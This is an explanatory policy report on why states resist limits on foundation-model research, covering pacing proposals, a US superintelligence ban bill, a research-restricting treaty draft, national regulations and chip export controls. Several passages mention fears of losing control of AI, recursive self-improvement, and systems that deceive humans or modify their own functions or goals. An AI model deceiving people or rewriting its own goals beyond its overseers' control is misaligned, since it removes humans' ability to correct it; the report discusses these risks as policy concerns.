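# Why states may resist limits on research and development of foundation models

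## What would a limit on foundation-model research restrict?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude run on foundation models, as do tools for writing software and searching the web. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, two members of the US Congress and the head of a leading AI company proposed rules that would slow, cap or forbid work on making these models more capable. All of them worry that people could lose control of the resulting systems. Governments have mostly not adopted such rules. Their reasons depend a good deal on what a given rule would stop, and the proposals differ greatly in scope.

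### How developers make a foundation model

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the training task is made from the data itself. For example, software hides a word in a sentence and the model has to predict it, so nobody needs to label millions of examples by hand. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because such a model is an unfinished base for more specialised systems. GPT-3, one of their examples, could take on a new task from a plain-language description, an ability its developers had neither trained for nor expected. An improvement in the base can carry over to every system built on it, and a limit on the base would affect those systems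 too.

Work on a new model starts with research into better training algorithms, model designs and ways of preparing data. Researchers test their ideas at small scale, which can be very cheap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them needed less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) provide, or about 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP, the standard unit of training compute) in total. A rule at this stage has little hardware to control, so it has to name the ideas and forbid people to work on them, fund them or publish them.

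Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers run bigger tests on the promising ones before committing to pretraining, the long run on many chips that produces the base model. The computation used in pretraining can be measured, so legislators can set a threshold in FLOP and forbid or license runs above it. They can also restrict the machines, as Senator Bernie Sanders tried to do in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would halt construction until Congress had legislated against the dangers of AI.

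After pretraining, developers train the base model further so that it follows instructions, writes working code or declines dangerous requests. This stage has usually taken less compute than pretraining, so a threshold that counts only the pretraining run can miss gains from further training. The developer then tests the model. A 2025 Senate bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would require systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to undergo federal review under the Department of Energy, and would fine developers who do not comply at least $1 million a day. After testing, the developer releases the model to outsiders. Once it is in use, a rule might limit what a hospital or a police force may do with it.

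Before release, and sometimes for months, a developer's own staff use the finished model, often to help build the next one. A rule on release does not restrict this use. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that building a model and deploying it are separate decisions, and that the direct effects on society come through deployment. Release is therefore the natural point for consumer protection, but restricting it does much less to address fears about the model itself or what a company might do with it internally.

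A limit on research and development slows, caps or forbids work that makes models more capable, so a government that imposes one goes without the capability, at least for a while. If it instead regulates release, the capability still exists inside its borders and the government has a say in who gets it. Most of the resistance discussed in later sections is resistance to going without the capability.

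### Compute, algorithms and data

Progress at the frontier (at or near the highest capability any model has reached) comes mainly from more compute, better algorithms and better data. Compute is the obvious target for a rule because it consists of chips, buildings and electricity. But Scher argues that a halt that restricted only compute would not last, because developers would keep finding better algorithms and data.

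Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of capability each year. After *t* years, a fixed cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a model that would have taken 2ᵗ × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. After three years, developers could stay within the cap and still train a model that would originally have taken eight times as much compute as the cap allows. The true rate is uncertain. An older talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, contains an explicit guess that factors other than compute had driven about half of AI progress over the preceding five years. Even if the true share were only a quarter, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability constant.

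A compute cap also slows the other two inputs somewhat. Scher cites work suggesting that several of the most consequential algorithmic advances pay off differently at large scale than at small scale, so researchers who cannot run large experiments will have trouble telling which ideas matter. He concedes that it is not publicly established how tightly compute constrains frontier research. If large experiments are indispensable, a compute cap would also restrict much of the progress in the other two inputs. If they are merely convenient, that progress could continue under the cap, and a lasting halt would require restricting research as well.

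AI systems that do research make it even harder to regulate research and use separately. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that models could not yet do this without human intervention and understanding, but might become able to "in the near future". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, which reports his statement, also mentions a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. AI is therefore already speeding up its own development, though people are still involved. Once a model can do the work of a research team, running it counts as research and development, so a government can no longer regulate the use of existing models without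 also regulating research.

### A waiting period

The mildest of three prominent proposals targets recursive self-improvement. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. As quoted in Turkish in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, the speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a competent agency could extend considerably. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.

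As worded, the waiting period does not stop human researchers from improving the next model themselves or with the help of last year's model, and it does not delay sales. Amodei would also allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests (alignment means making a model behave as people intend), according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026).

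The share of time lost to the wait depends on how often new models arrive. If a developer finished a markedly stronger model every six months, the wait would keep each one out of capability research for a third to a half of its time as the developer's strongest model. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would take up about 8 per cent of that time. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI thought even the longer wait was far too weak. "Nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating," he said, in a comment that Common Dreams (2026) reprinted.

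Yoon's complaint fits the waiting period better than it fits the fifth principle. As InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes it, that principle would allow the authorities to block a model's training or operation when its capabilities pass certain limits and safety measures have not kept up. This is a limit on research and development in the full sense, though a conditional one, and its effect depends on where the limits are set and who measures the capabilities. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably how dangerous a model may become, according to Common Dreams. Amodei rules out anything stronger, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

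### A ban and a pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. It would also pause work on "advanced" systems, which the bill's summary defines as those trained using 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

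After that, work could resume under licence. A company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The pause would not cover systems below the threshold. Casar, with medical breakthroughs in mind, stressed that the bill would not pause all AI.

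The wording of the permanent ban changed within three weeks. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the plan on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. At that time, the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, including any that someone could easily modify to do so. The 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The change excludes a model that only equals people at many tasks, which the first wording would have covered. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, regardless of its performance in other areas.

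The Sanders-Casar bill also addresses what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that show these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. A ban would reach far more systems than a watch list would. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

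The bill thus uses two tests, training compute and capability, and each covers a weakness in the other. A developer can count operations before a training run starts, but an efficient model may fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. The capability test covers such a model, though the developer may learn only after building it that it is illegal. The sponsors seem to expect this, because the new department's duties include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence.

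### A treaty that reaches the ideas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, has drafted an agreement between states that goes further than either American plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would cap the scale of AI training with FLOP thresholds, track AI chips to verify the caps, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating easier. The halt would last until development could proceed without the risks that worry MIRI.

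The treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It has a whole article on research. It designates five kinds of work as restricted:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would raise capability or make AI cheaper to develop, deploy or use
- training methods that spread the work over many sites or run on consumer hardware
- research into kinds of AI other than machine learning
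- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of a new international agency would sort restricted research into "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" research, which no party may conduct or allow. The division could later move the boundary between the two. The ban would also cover funding, hosting, teaching and publishing banned research.

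The first category is broad enough to cover a technique that halved the cost of running a frontier model without making it more capable, and the agency would have to decide whether to ban it. Such techniques would be restricted because the cap limits the number of operations, and more efficient methods get more capability from the same number. Consumer hardware is also on the list because nobody can track chips in millions of homes.

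Scher explains that a limit would require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stop frontier capabilities research but let them keep serving their current models. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and he expects total effort on such research to fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. Checking compliance is a separate and harder problem.

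A government that accepted Amodei's waiting period would give up some months of work from one model. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, it would give up large training runs for as long as the pause lasted, and superintelligence permanently. MIRI's treaty would also require it to give up the knowledge gained from research, including knowledge that a university group could produce with a few chips.

### Who resists, and how

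"The state" is shorthand here for several bodies with different things to lose. Heads of government sign treaties and answer for the country's standing. Defence ministries want the capabilities, and science and industry ministries pay for much of the work that leads to them. Legislatures write the statutes and approve the funding, while regulators have to carry out the rules with the staff they are given. These bodies may disagree. The week Sanders and Casar introduced their ban, President Trump told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

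Outright refusal is the most visible form of resistance, but a government can also accept a limit and weaken it. It can exempt its military programmes, delay the starting date, or raise a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, which looks like a technicality but allows ten times as much training compute. It can also keep the power to block a model, but only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. An industry-written draft of October 2026 would have done this, according to Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, as reported by Common Dreams.

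Delaying implementation can hurt developers as well as help them. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause ends only once the new department has its staff and rules, so Congress would prolong the pause by underfunding the department. Under MIRI's treaty, delay would help developers, because there is no list of banned research until the agency has sorted restricted research into controlled and banned.

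## What have governments said and done about such limits?

By December 2026, no major government had capped or forbidden research that makes foundation models more capable. Most existing binding rules take effect when a developer offers a model to the public. The table lists the main measures and the reason each government gave at the time.

| Government | Measure | What it restricts | Position of research | Stated reason |
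|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Nothing; it clears away earlier rules | Unrestricted | Competitiveness, national security, "human flourishing" |
| United States | White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing binding; six companies promise controls and audits | Companies monitor their own training | Safety and public trust |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Services offered to the public | Exempt until a service opens to the public | Development and security together |
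| European Union | AI Act, 2024 | Sale and use of AI, with extra duties for the most capable general models | Mostly exempt before a model goes on the market | Health, safety and rights; for the exemption, freedom of science |
| United Kingdom | Legislative programme, July 2024 | Promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models | No bill in 2024 or 2025 | Safety |
| India | AI governance guidelines, November 2025 | Nothing new | Unrestricted | Innovation |
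| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed January 2025 | Would have covered high-impact commercial systems | Non-commercial research outside its scope | Preventing harm and biased output |

### From reporting duties to "dominance"

The United States came closest to a federal rule on development in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to start or continue training.

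In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of Biden's Commerce Department, also considered whether to stop developers from publishing the weights of capable models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NTIA noted the argument that restrictions could make biological weapons harder to design and deny "countries of concern" something to build on. But it wrote that restrictions might also hamper research into foundation models, including safety research, and drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. It added that the risks would remain if other capable countries did not adopt similar restrictions. NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting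 them later.

NTIA was considering limits on releasing model weights, which would be far milder than a cap on training because developers would still have their models. Two of the drawbacks NTIA listed, losing talent and leaving rivals unrestricted, would be at least as large under a cap.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required officials to identify anything done under Biden's order that hindered that policy, to suspend, revise or rescind it, and to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The order named only one defect of AI systems, ideological bias.

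The order also commissioned the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race". In its epigraph, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The White House wrote that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. The plan provides for government testing of frontier models for national-security risks. It does not call for new federal regulation of AI, as PYMNTS noted in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, but it does call for wider export controls against adversaries. Vice President Vance had been more explicit about research that February, when he argued at a summit in Paris that restricting AI's development would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations.

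In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The General Assembly had just set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, neither of which could forbid research. Kratsios was objecting to institutions that might lead to limits, though no government had yet proposed any at the UN.

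### Washington's answer to the calls for pacing

In spring 2026 the administration seemed ready to go further. Previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears that attackers would exploit software flaws much faster, and officials considered requiring government clearance before companies released certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

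The order that Trump signed in June was weaker. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the order let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details of the review framework on the day officials were due to brief companies on it.

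Also in June, the government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that officials used export-control law because there was no AI safety statute. This is the strongest evidence that the administration will sometimes restrict a leading American company despite the race with China. However, the ban covered two finished models with a specific suspected weakness, and did not limit research in general.

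When Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026, the heads of several rival companies supported him. Trump rejected the idea within days, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also called the companies' warnings "a hoax", denied that robots would take over the world, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

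David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, suspected "regulatory capture", with established companies wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. He said he would support the companies if they chose to slow down over a frightening unreleased model, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

Different things would overcome each of these objections. If Trump's objection is rivalry with China, he might accept a slowdown once he was confident that China was slowing too. If he thinks the danger is imaginary, a Chinese promise would not change his mind, though a serious accident might. Sacks objects to compulsion, so neither a Chinese slowdown nor an accident would necessarily satisfy him. *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical essay in Truthdig, emphasizes rivalry. It argues that once the administration treats technological primacy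 as a national-security imperative, it can describe any slowdown as strategically dangerous. That is a fair account of the rivalry argument, but Trump's talk of a hoax suggests that he would resist a slowdown even without it.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control, all of them voluntary. Each company promised to:

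- monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator
- give a committee of its board oversight of the whole arrangement

The one-page text commits companies to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models during training as well as deployment, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. It therefore covers an earlier stage of development than a rule on release would. But the signatories named no finding that would require a company to stop training, and they left the companies to fix any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they also did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI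 Accord* quotes Trump praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories did acknowledge that turning the promises into law might eventually make sense.

### Congress and the states

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, but some states have acted. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside evaluators and report critical incidents. These developers must also assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which a rule that applied only to releases would not cover. The law does not cap training or give any official the power to stop a training run.

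The White House has tried to limit state AI rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some grants from states that keep them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that he presented a single national framework as necessary to keep pace with China. According to the National Law Review, the administration also signalled resistance in its March 2026 policy framework to state laws that it saw as regulating model development.

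Many legislators sided with the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against including a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*). After Trump's order, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted that his state would keep regulating AI. Many opponents of the moratorium worried about child safety and copyright, so the vote is weak evidence about support for limits on frontier research.

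Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, names three Democrats who want limits on development itself. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and Representative-elect William Lawrence campaigned for a pause on AI development.

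The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, is narrower and has the best claim to bipartisan support, with 11 co-sponsors from the two parties. It would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That power would cover research, but only in an emergency. A developer could keep improving its models for years without meeting that threshold, and an official who waited for proof of imminent catastrophe might act too late.

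Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without him. If she does, the bill will have more provisions on research but lose much of its appeal to Republicans.

Democrats would need votes from outside their party to pass most bills in the Senate, because overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes, four more than they have. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Democrats are 11 senators and 31 representatives short. The law firm Jones Walker, in *AI After The Midterms* (2026), also notes that the election leaves Trump's executive orders in force.

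The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* reports that Democrats disagree about licensing, federal charters, liability and taxes, and predicts that comprehensive legislation will remain out of reach unless there is a major AI incident. Some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, is more hopeful that the new majorities could push a bill through over the next few years, although the White House would probably respond coolly. But a safety bill need not limit research. The accord that Trump signed already includes independent audits as a voluntary promise, whereas a waiting period or a pause would require him to accept what he rejected in September. Amodei's second essay, which proposed the waiting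 period, met with "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### China's government and its advisers

China regulated generative AI earlier than most countries, but did not restrict research. Seven government agencies issued interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The draft that the internet regulator published in April contained no such exemption, so officials added it during the consultation.

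Under these measures, a Chinese laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally. To offer a public chatbot, it must take responsibility for the legality of the training data and the content the model produces, and services able to influence public opinion need a security assessment. A company that intends to launch such a service therefore has to consider the rules during training. The measures regulate a model's training data and output but do not limit its capability.

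Chinese state plans since then have pushed for more research. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for using AI throughout the economy and for stronger basic research on models. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (July 2026) reported that China had spent the year narrowing the gap with the United States, building its own international governance body and betting on open-source models.

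At a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June 2026, Chinese Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance failed to keep up, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. A month earlier, Beijing had confirmed that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. Neither the warning nor the announcement committed the government to slowing research.

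In December 2026, days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on the dangers of frontier AI, several senior Chinese experts rejected a slowdown more directly at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organised the forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The speakers advise the state or run research institutes, but were not announcing government policy.

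Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount." According to the Free Press Journal, he thought regulators should not curb progress over any single worry, but he would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or independently rewrite their own goals. The Sanders–Casar bill also treats a system's ability to modify its own functions as a sign of danger, so Gao and the bill's American sponsors might agree on restricting some systems while disagreeing about a general pause.

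Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. His argument resembled Sacks's. Gong compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, objected to Gao's approach on the grounds that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, a rule that restricts only dangerous systems may take effect after someone has built one.

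The panellists were more positive about cooperation with Washington. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. The status of both is unclear. According to the Free Press Journal, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on the subject at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Gong wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Such an agreement would leave each country free to train whatever models it likes, but it would give their officials practice in telling each other about failures.

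### The European Union's line between research and the market

The EU has the most extensive binding AI rules of any major power, but its legislators deliberately exempted research. The AI Act of 2024 does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. Under Article 2, it also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. According to the preamble, this is because the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. A separate exemption covers AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever develops it.

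The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Legislators settled on these duties after France and Germany had pressed for lighter treatment. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

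These duties are hard to reconcile with the research exemption. A company planning a large training run may know months ahead that it will pass 10²⁵ operations, and the risks it must assess include those from development. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission counted a model's life from the start of its main pretraining run. A developer that intends to sell in Europe therefore has reason to begin its safety work during training. A developer that never puts its model on the European market can rely on the exemption.

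The Sanders–Casar bill uses the same threshold as the EU AI Act, 10²⁵ operations, but would require work to pause at that point. Under the Act, a developer that passes the threshold takes on extra duties and can continue. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can demand safeguards, restrict the model's availability on the market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The Act gives the Commission no general power to forbid a training run on the grounds that the resulting model would be too capable.

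### The United Kingdom, India and Canada

The British government has wavered on regulating frontier AI. In November 2023 it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to study the risks but did not set any limits. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to legislate requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the final declaration. US Vice President JD Vance criticized excessive regulation at the summit, whereas British officials objected that the declaration did too little on global governance and national security.

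India has been more consistent. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" among their principles and rely mainly on existing law.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated high-impact commercial systems, but it lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a member of Parliament asked a witness what would happen if Canada restricted development under a treaty that Russia or China had not joined. He suggested that adversaries might go ahead while Canada failed to develop the models it would need to defend itself. The Canadian government has not adopted this view as its position.

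### Limits on someone else's research

Governments that refuse limits at home may still impose them on other countries. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. These chips are used to train models, so the controls work as a cap on Chinese training compute. China never agreed to this cap, and American companies face no similar one.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Congress also wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Under the latest version of one bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, companies could never sell their most advanced chips to China or let Chinese customers use such chips remotely. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries,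 both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei backs three of the export-control bills under discussion. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks restrictions abroad complement pacing at home, because a larger lead would give American companies more time for safety.

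Export controls on chips make it harder for officials to oppose limits on the grounds that restricting compute has no effect on progress, since the controls are meant to slow Chinese AI. Officials can still argue that they would rather slow China than their own country, or that a voluntary limit would be harder to enforce than an export ban.

American decisions on chip exports also cast doubt on how far governments' stated reasons explain what they do. Trump says he refuses to slow American companies because the United States has to stay ahead of China. Yet in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues.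 Alibaba could buy 75,000 of them and Tencent twice as many, although the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped sending H200s to China.

These approvals suggest that staying ahead of China does not outrank every other aim. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who buy American chips will stay dependent on them, and that a ban would only speed up the growth of Chinese chipmakers. They may be right, but this approach gives a rival's research some help now in return for influence later. Nvidia's commercial interest would also explain the decision. The law firm WilmerHale says in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that lawmakers are likely to ask whether political or industry pressure affected the licences.

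Trump also cited rivalry with China when he moved against state AI laws in general, though some of those laws, such as Illinois's rules on biometric data, have little to do with how fast developers train frontier models. He may believe the argument and still use it where it doesn't apply.

Li Qiang's warning about losing control is also weak evidence of what China would accept in a treaty. He was speaking to business leaders, and the same speech presented China's economy as a "safe haven".

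## Why does a wide range of uses make a limit costly?

America's AI action plan and China's "AI Plus" policy both concern the whole economy, and governments that defend unrestricted AI research rarely name a particular product they would lose. Economists have long studied technologies with such broad effects, and their work helps explain why officials expect a limit on foundation-model research to cost far more than a ban on a single product.

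### General-purpose technologies

In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described steam power, electricity and semiconductors as general-purpose technologies. Many industries use such a technology, it keeps improving for decades, and it makes further inventions worthwhile in those industries. Electric motors, for example, let factory owners give each machine its own drive instead of connecting every machine to one steam-driven shaft. They could then lay out the factory to suit the work, and much of the gain came from the new layout.

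These complementary inventions also encourage improvements to the technology itself. Better motors lead engineers to design better machines, which enlarge the market for motors. Motor makers and machine designers each earn only part of the value they create for the other, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that markets would tend to produce too little of both kinds of invention, and too late. On this view, governments should encourage research on a general-purpose technology, whereas a limit discourages it.

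Foundation models have a wide range of uses, at least potentially. Alan Hickey of OpenAI argues in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that they are becoming general-purpose technologies (the "GPT" of the title), and points to writing, programming, legal analysis and help with medical diagnosis. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that generative AI could automate some of the work in all 22 groups of American occupations it covers, from 75.5 per cent of tasks in office and administrative jobs to 2.6 per cent in cleaning and grounds maintenance. The figure for doctors, nurses and similar professions is 23.1 per cent.

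The models have also kept improving. Evidence of complementary inventions is thinner, which is normal for a young technology. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Trajtenberg and Elhanan Helpman, models an economy in which productivity grows slowly or even falls while firms develop what they need to use a new technology well, and grows faster only afterwards. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives an example from the 1990s, when much of America's productivity revival came from shops that used computers to reorganise logistics and stock, years after personal computers had become common.

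AI does not seem to have reached that point. Arnon cites a survey in which 26.4 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024, a pace of adoption roughly similar to that of the personal computer in the early 1980s. But many users spend little time with it. The Economist reports a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and co-authors, which found that executives spend about an hour and a half a week with AI. It also reports that nine in ten senior managers see no measurable gain in labour productivity. The economist Alex Imas was a little more optimistic in a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, where he said that a large upward revision to the national data was showing the first signs of gains from AI.

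Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has done much of the research on both the gains and the risks from AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls AI "simply the latest" general-purpose technology in one sense, but adds that automating intelligence could have broader effects than electricity did.

### Why a limit looks badly aimed

A foundation model might have 100 uses, each worth $1 billion a year to a country, with two of them dangerous. Banning one dangerous use would cost the country $1 billion a year. Stopping the research that would produce the model would cost it $100 billion a year, nearly all of it from uses that nobody objects to. An official who compares those figures will ask why the government can't just police the two dangerous uses.

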